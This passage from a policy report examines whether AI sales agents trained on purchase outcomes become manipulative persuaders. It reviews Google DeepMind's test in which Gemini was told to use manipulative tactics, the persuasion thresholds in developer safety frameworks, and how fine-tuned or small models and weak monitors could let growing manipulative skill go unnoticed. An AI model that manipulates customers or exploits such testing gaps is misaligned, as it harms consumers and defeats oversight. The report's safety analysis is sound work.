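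- The lack of extra returns and cancellations has a 70% chance if Javo has the skill and a 90% chance if it doesn't, which lowers the estimate to 20%.

The regret figures barely change the estimate because a skilled persuader might sell people things they are happy to keep. The figures matter more for judging whether Javo harms its customers, but they are not conclusive because the average could hide high regret in a small vulnerable group. Tannenbaum excluded shops that sell age-restricted products and did not compare vulnerable customers with others.

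The figures also have to be right. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and his revenue figures are hard to reconcile. If there is an even chance that the results are uninformative, the estimate falls to about 12%, roughly halfway between 5% and 20%.

The missing political test would be more informative than all of these observations. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, a pass would raise the estimate from 12% to about 73%, while a failure would lower it to about 5%. An observer with a limited budget should pay for that test before running a larger sales trial.

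### What would lower concern?

A test that finds no effect is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect one. Suppose researchers gave a sales-trained model and a copy without that training 10,000 conversations each about a little-known ballot measure, and the two were equally persuasive. The uncertainty in the difference would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, which would rule out a lead as large as the one AI had over champion debaters. Similar results with two or three other models would be strong evidence that skill at selling doesn't carry over to other kinds of persuasion.

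It would also be reassuring if gains shrank with every training round, especially if the company kept collecting more data and using larger models, or if a sales agent's advantage disappeared when customers could also consult a neutral assistant. In the sponsored-book experiment, adding a second assistant with no sponsor might bring the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61% back down toward 20%. That would suggest that the first assistant's influence came from controlling how people compared the books, which competition can fix more easily than exceptional persuasive skill.

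It would also be good news if honest systems sold as well as dishonest ones, because companies would then have little reason to tolerate deception. So far, discouraging inaccurate or dishonest text has made systems somewhat less persuasive, both at Baidu and in Wei and colleagues' experiments. But those results come from predicted conversions and simulated listeners, not real customers. A shop could test this on its customers by randomly assigning them to an agent trained only on sales or one that also loses reward for every false claim, with the same filters on both.

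## Do AI developers' safety frameworks watch for these signs?

Developers' safety frameworks barely cover systems trained to sell. In these documents, AI companies commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards once a model passes a stated threshold. Google has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion. Both companies' published tests are of general-purpose models before release, but sales training often happens later, on smaller models, and in another part of the company or at another company.

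### What each developer has committed to

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. It dropped the category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

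OpenAI's announcement did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Measurability is very unlikely, since researchers have now measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. The last criterion is more likely, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. But that criterion would also exclude a system that got slightly better at selling every month for five years, which is how a platform would probably develop the skill.

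Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. But an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and added that the risk is hard to test before release.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This matches the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. But OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. It calls its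 approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of such a model, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

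xAI (2026) names harmful manipulation as a risk domain too, following the EU code. Its published test is much weaker than Google's. In a game called MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small older model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That conclusion needs better evidence than a word game without human players, especially as xAI's models were among those that out-persuaded human experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests.

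Version 1.1 of Meta's framework ties its thresholds to catastrophes that Meta's AI would "uniquely enable", and concentrates on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Even a very persuasive AI ad writer would probably not meet that test, because propagandists have many other tools. Anthropic's October 2024 policy acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for persuasion, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

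### How Google tests for manipulation

The most thorough published test by a developer comes from Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The team, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were invented. The test had four steps:

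1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. About a third read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation. For half of these people, its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.
3. Participants rated their view again.
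4. They decided whether to act on it, for example by investing part of a bonus in the fund they preferred or giving up part of it for a supplement trial.

Gemini changed people's minds more often than the cards did on investments and public policy. On investments, it also got more people to commit money. Its results on supplements were poor, and without the manipulative instructions it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to, but the cards in that part of the study were also unusually persuasive.

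In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it was not. It was about equally good at changing people's views on policy with or without that instruction. People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, though this is only a correlation.

OpenAI prefers monitoring, but a monitor that scans conversations for manipulative language could miss a very persuasive system that rarely uses any. Only a comparison with a control group would reveal how persuasive it is.

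The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. It also found that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The second finding offers little reassurance about commercial systems, because nobody outside a company would normally learn that its sales agent had become unusually persuasive.

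### Would this test catch a system tuned on sales?

It could, if someone ran it on the right model and with enough people.

Google relied on a smaller study when it decided to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain that found no significant difference in success between the new model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were well below the level that would trigger an alert, which the report doesn't specify.

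At most 421 people can have talked to each model. If half of them changed their view, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 10 percentage points, by the usual rule of thumb. A study of that size could detect a sudden, large increase in persuasiveness, but steady commercial tuning would probably produce smaller gains. Five rounds of tuning that each added two points could all go undetected if Google compared each version only with the one before.

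Google also would not necessarily repeat the test after training a model for sales. It reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the earlier judgment that the model was safe. To decide, it considers factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and sometimes runs lighter versions of its risk tests. Training a model to sell loans might not raise its benchmark scores in mathematics or coding.

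Yet later training alone can change how persuasive a model is, as it did with GPT-4o in the British conversation experiments. A company would normally turn a general model into a sales agent by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized OpenAI in 2025 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune.

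Many commercial systems would not count as frontier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers usually estimate this number as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The Llama 2 model behind AdLlama has seven billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Training it further on ad clicks would have added very little.

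Excluding small models makes sense for most dangers. For example, a model that can't write working code won't design a cyberattack. It makes less sense for persuasion, because researchers in the British experiments turned a small open model into a fairly strong persuader. Google keeps the option to assess models behind the frontier, but does not commit to doing so whenever a team trains one on purchase outcomes.

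The frameworks also concentrate on misuse by outsiders. Google places manipulation under misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using its models to cause harm. Google's own advertising staff would not ordinarily count as threat actors when they try to raise a furniture shop's conversions. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. Neither company's framework requires outside vendors, such as the maker of the sales agent Javo, to test anything.

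The researchers who have the best test for manipulation often don't have access to a sales-trained model, and nothing requires the people who do to run the test, though both groups may work for the same company. Google DeepMind's researchers could run the policy part of their study on a sales-trained model and a copy without that training. This would come close to the missing experiment on whether skill at selling carries over to changing people's beliefs. They have published their procedures, so an advertising company could do the same.

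### Don't advertising rules already cover this?

One argument for leaving selling out of safety frameworks is that other controls already cover it. Advertising law bans false claims, fraud teams look for scams, and cheated customers complain or ask for refunds. This argument holds for most of the harm that bad sales systems do today. An agent that invents discounts or hides a fee breaks existing rules, and a consumer regulator is better placed to stop it than an AI safety team.

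The reply works less well for a system that breaks no rule. Suppose a lender's AI agent offers two loans. It describes both accurately, discloses that it is an AI and never invents a deadline. But it has learned from past sales which true facts to mention first to which customers, and the share choosing the more expensive loan rises from 20% to 35%. Out of 100,000 borrowers, 15,000 now pay more than they otherwise would. If each pays £60 more, they lose £900,000 in total.

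An advertising regulator would find no false statement, and the fraud team would find that every borrower got the loan they had agreed to. Few customers would complain, because they wouldn't know they had lost £60. Similarly, few readers in the sponsored-book experiment noticed an unlabeled chatbot's bias. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but the ban would be unlikely to cover a £60 loss because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it applies only where "significant harm" results or is likely.

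Some financial regulators also expect firms to check that customers get good results, and that duty might cover this agent. But a regulator would first have to know that the agent had changed people's choices, and the lender would know this only if it had kept a control group.

This isn't a catastrophe, and a good human salesperson does much the same. The £900,000 is a matter for consumer policy, and the loan figures alone don't show that the agent could change anyone's politics. Its success still justifies testing whether it could. A compliance department has no reason to order that test, because its job is to find broken rules.

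### What only the company can see

Only the company has the records needed to check three of the warning signs: whether its gains are shrinking from one training round to the next, whether the extra sales come mainly from a few vulnerable people, and whether an agent sells more as it remembers more about each customer. The first check requires the versions from earlier rounds, which outsiders don't have.

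Outsiders can partly check for some of the other signs, for example by surveying customers about regret or paying people to discuss an unfamiliar policy with a sales agent. But to show that sales training caused any persuasive skill they found, they would need a copy of the model from before that training.

The company may not know either whether its model has become better at changing beliefs. Its advertising team can see that conversions have risen without asking why, while its safety team tests the general model and never sees the sales figures. A developer could fix much of this by repeating the manipulation test whenever it trains a model of any size on clicks, purchases or sales conversations. Based on the earlier estimates of sample size and cost per conversation, testing a model before and after its sales training to detect a gain of 2.3 points would cost about $13,000.
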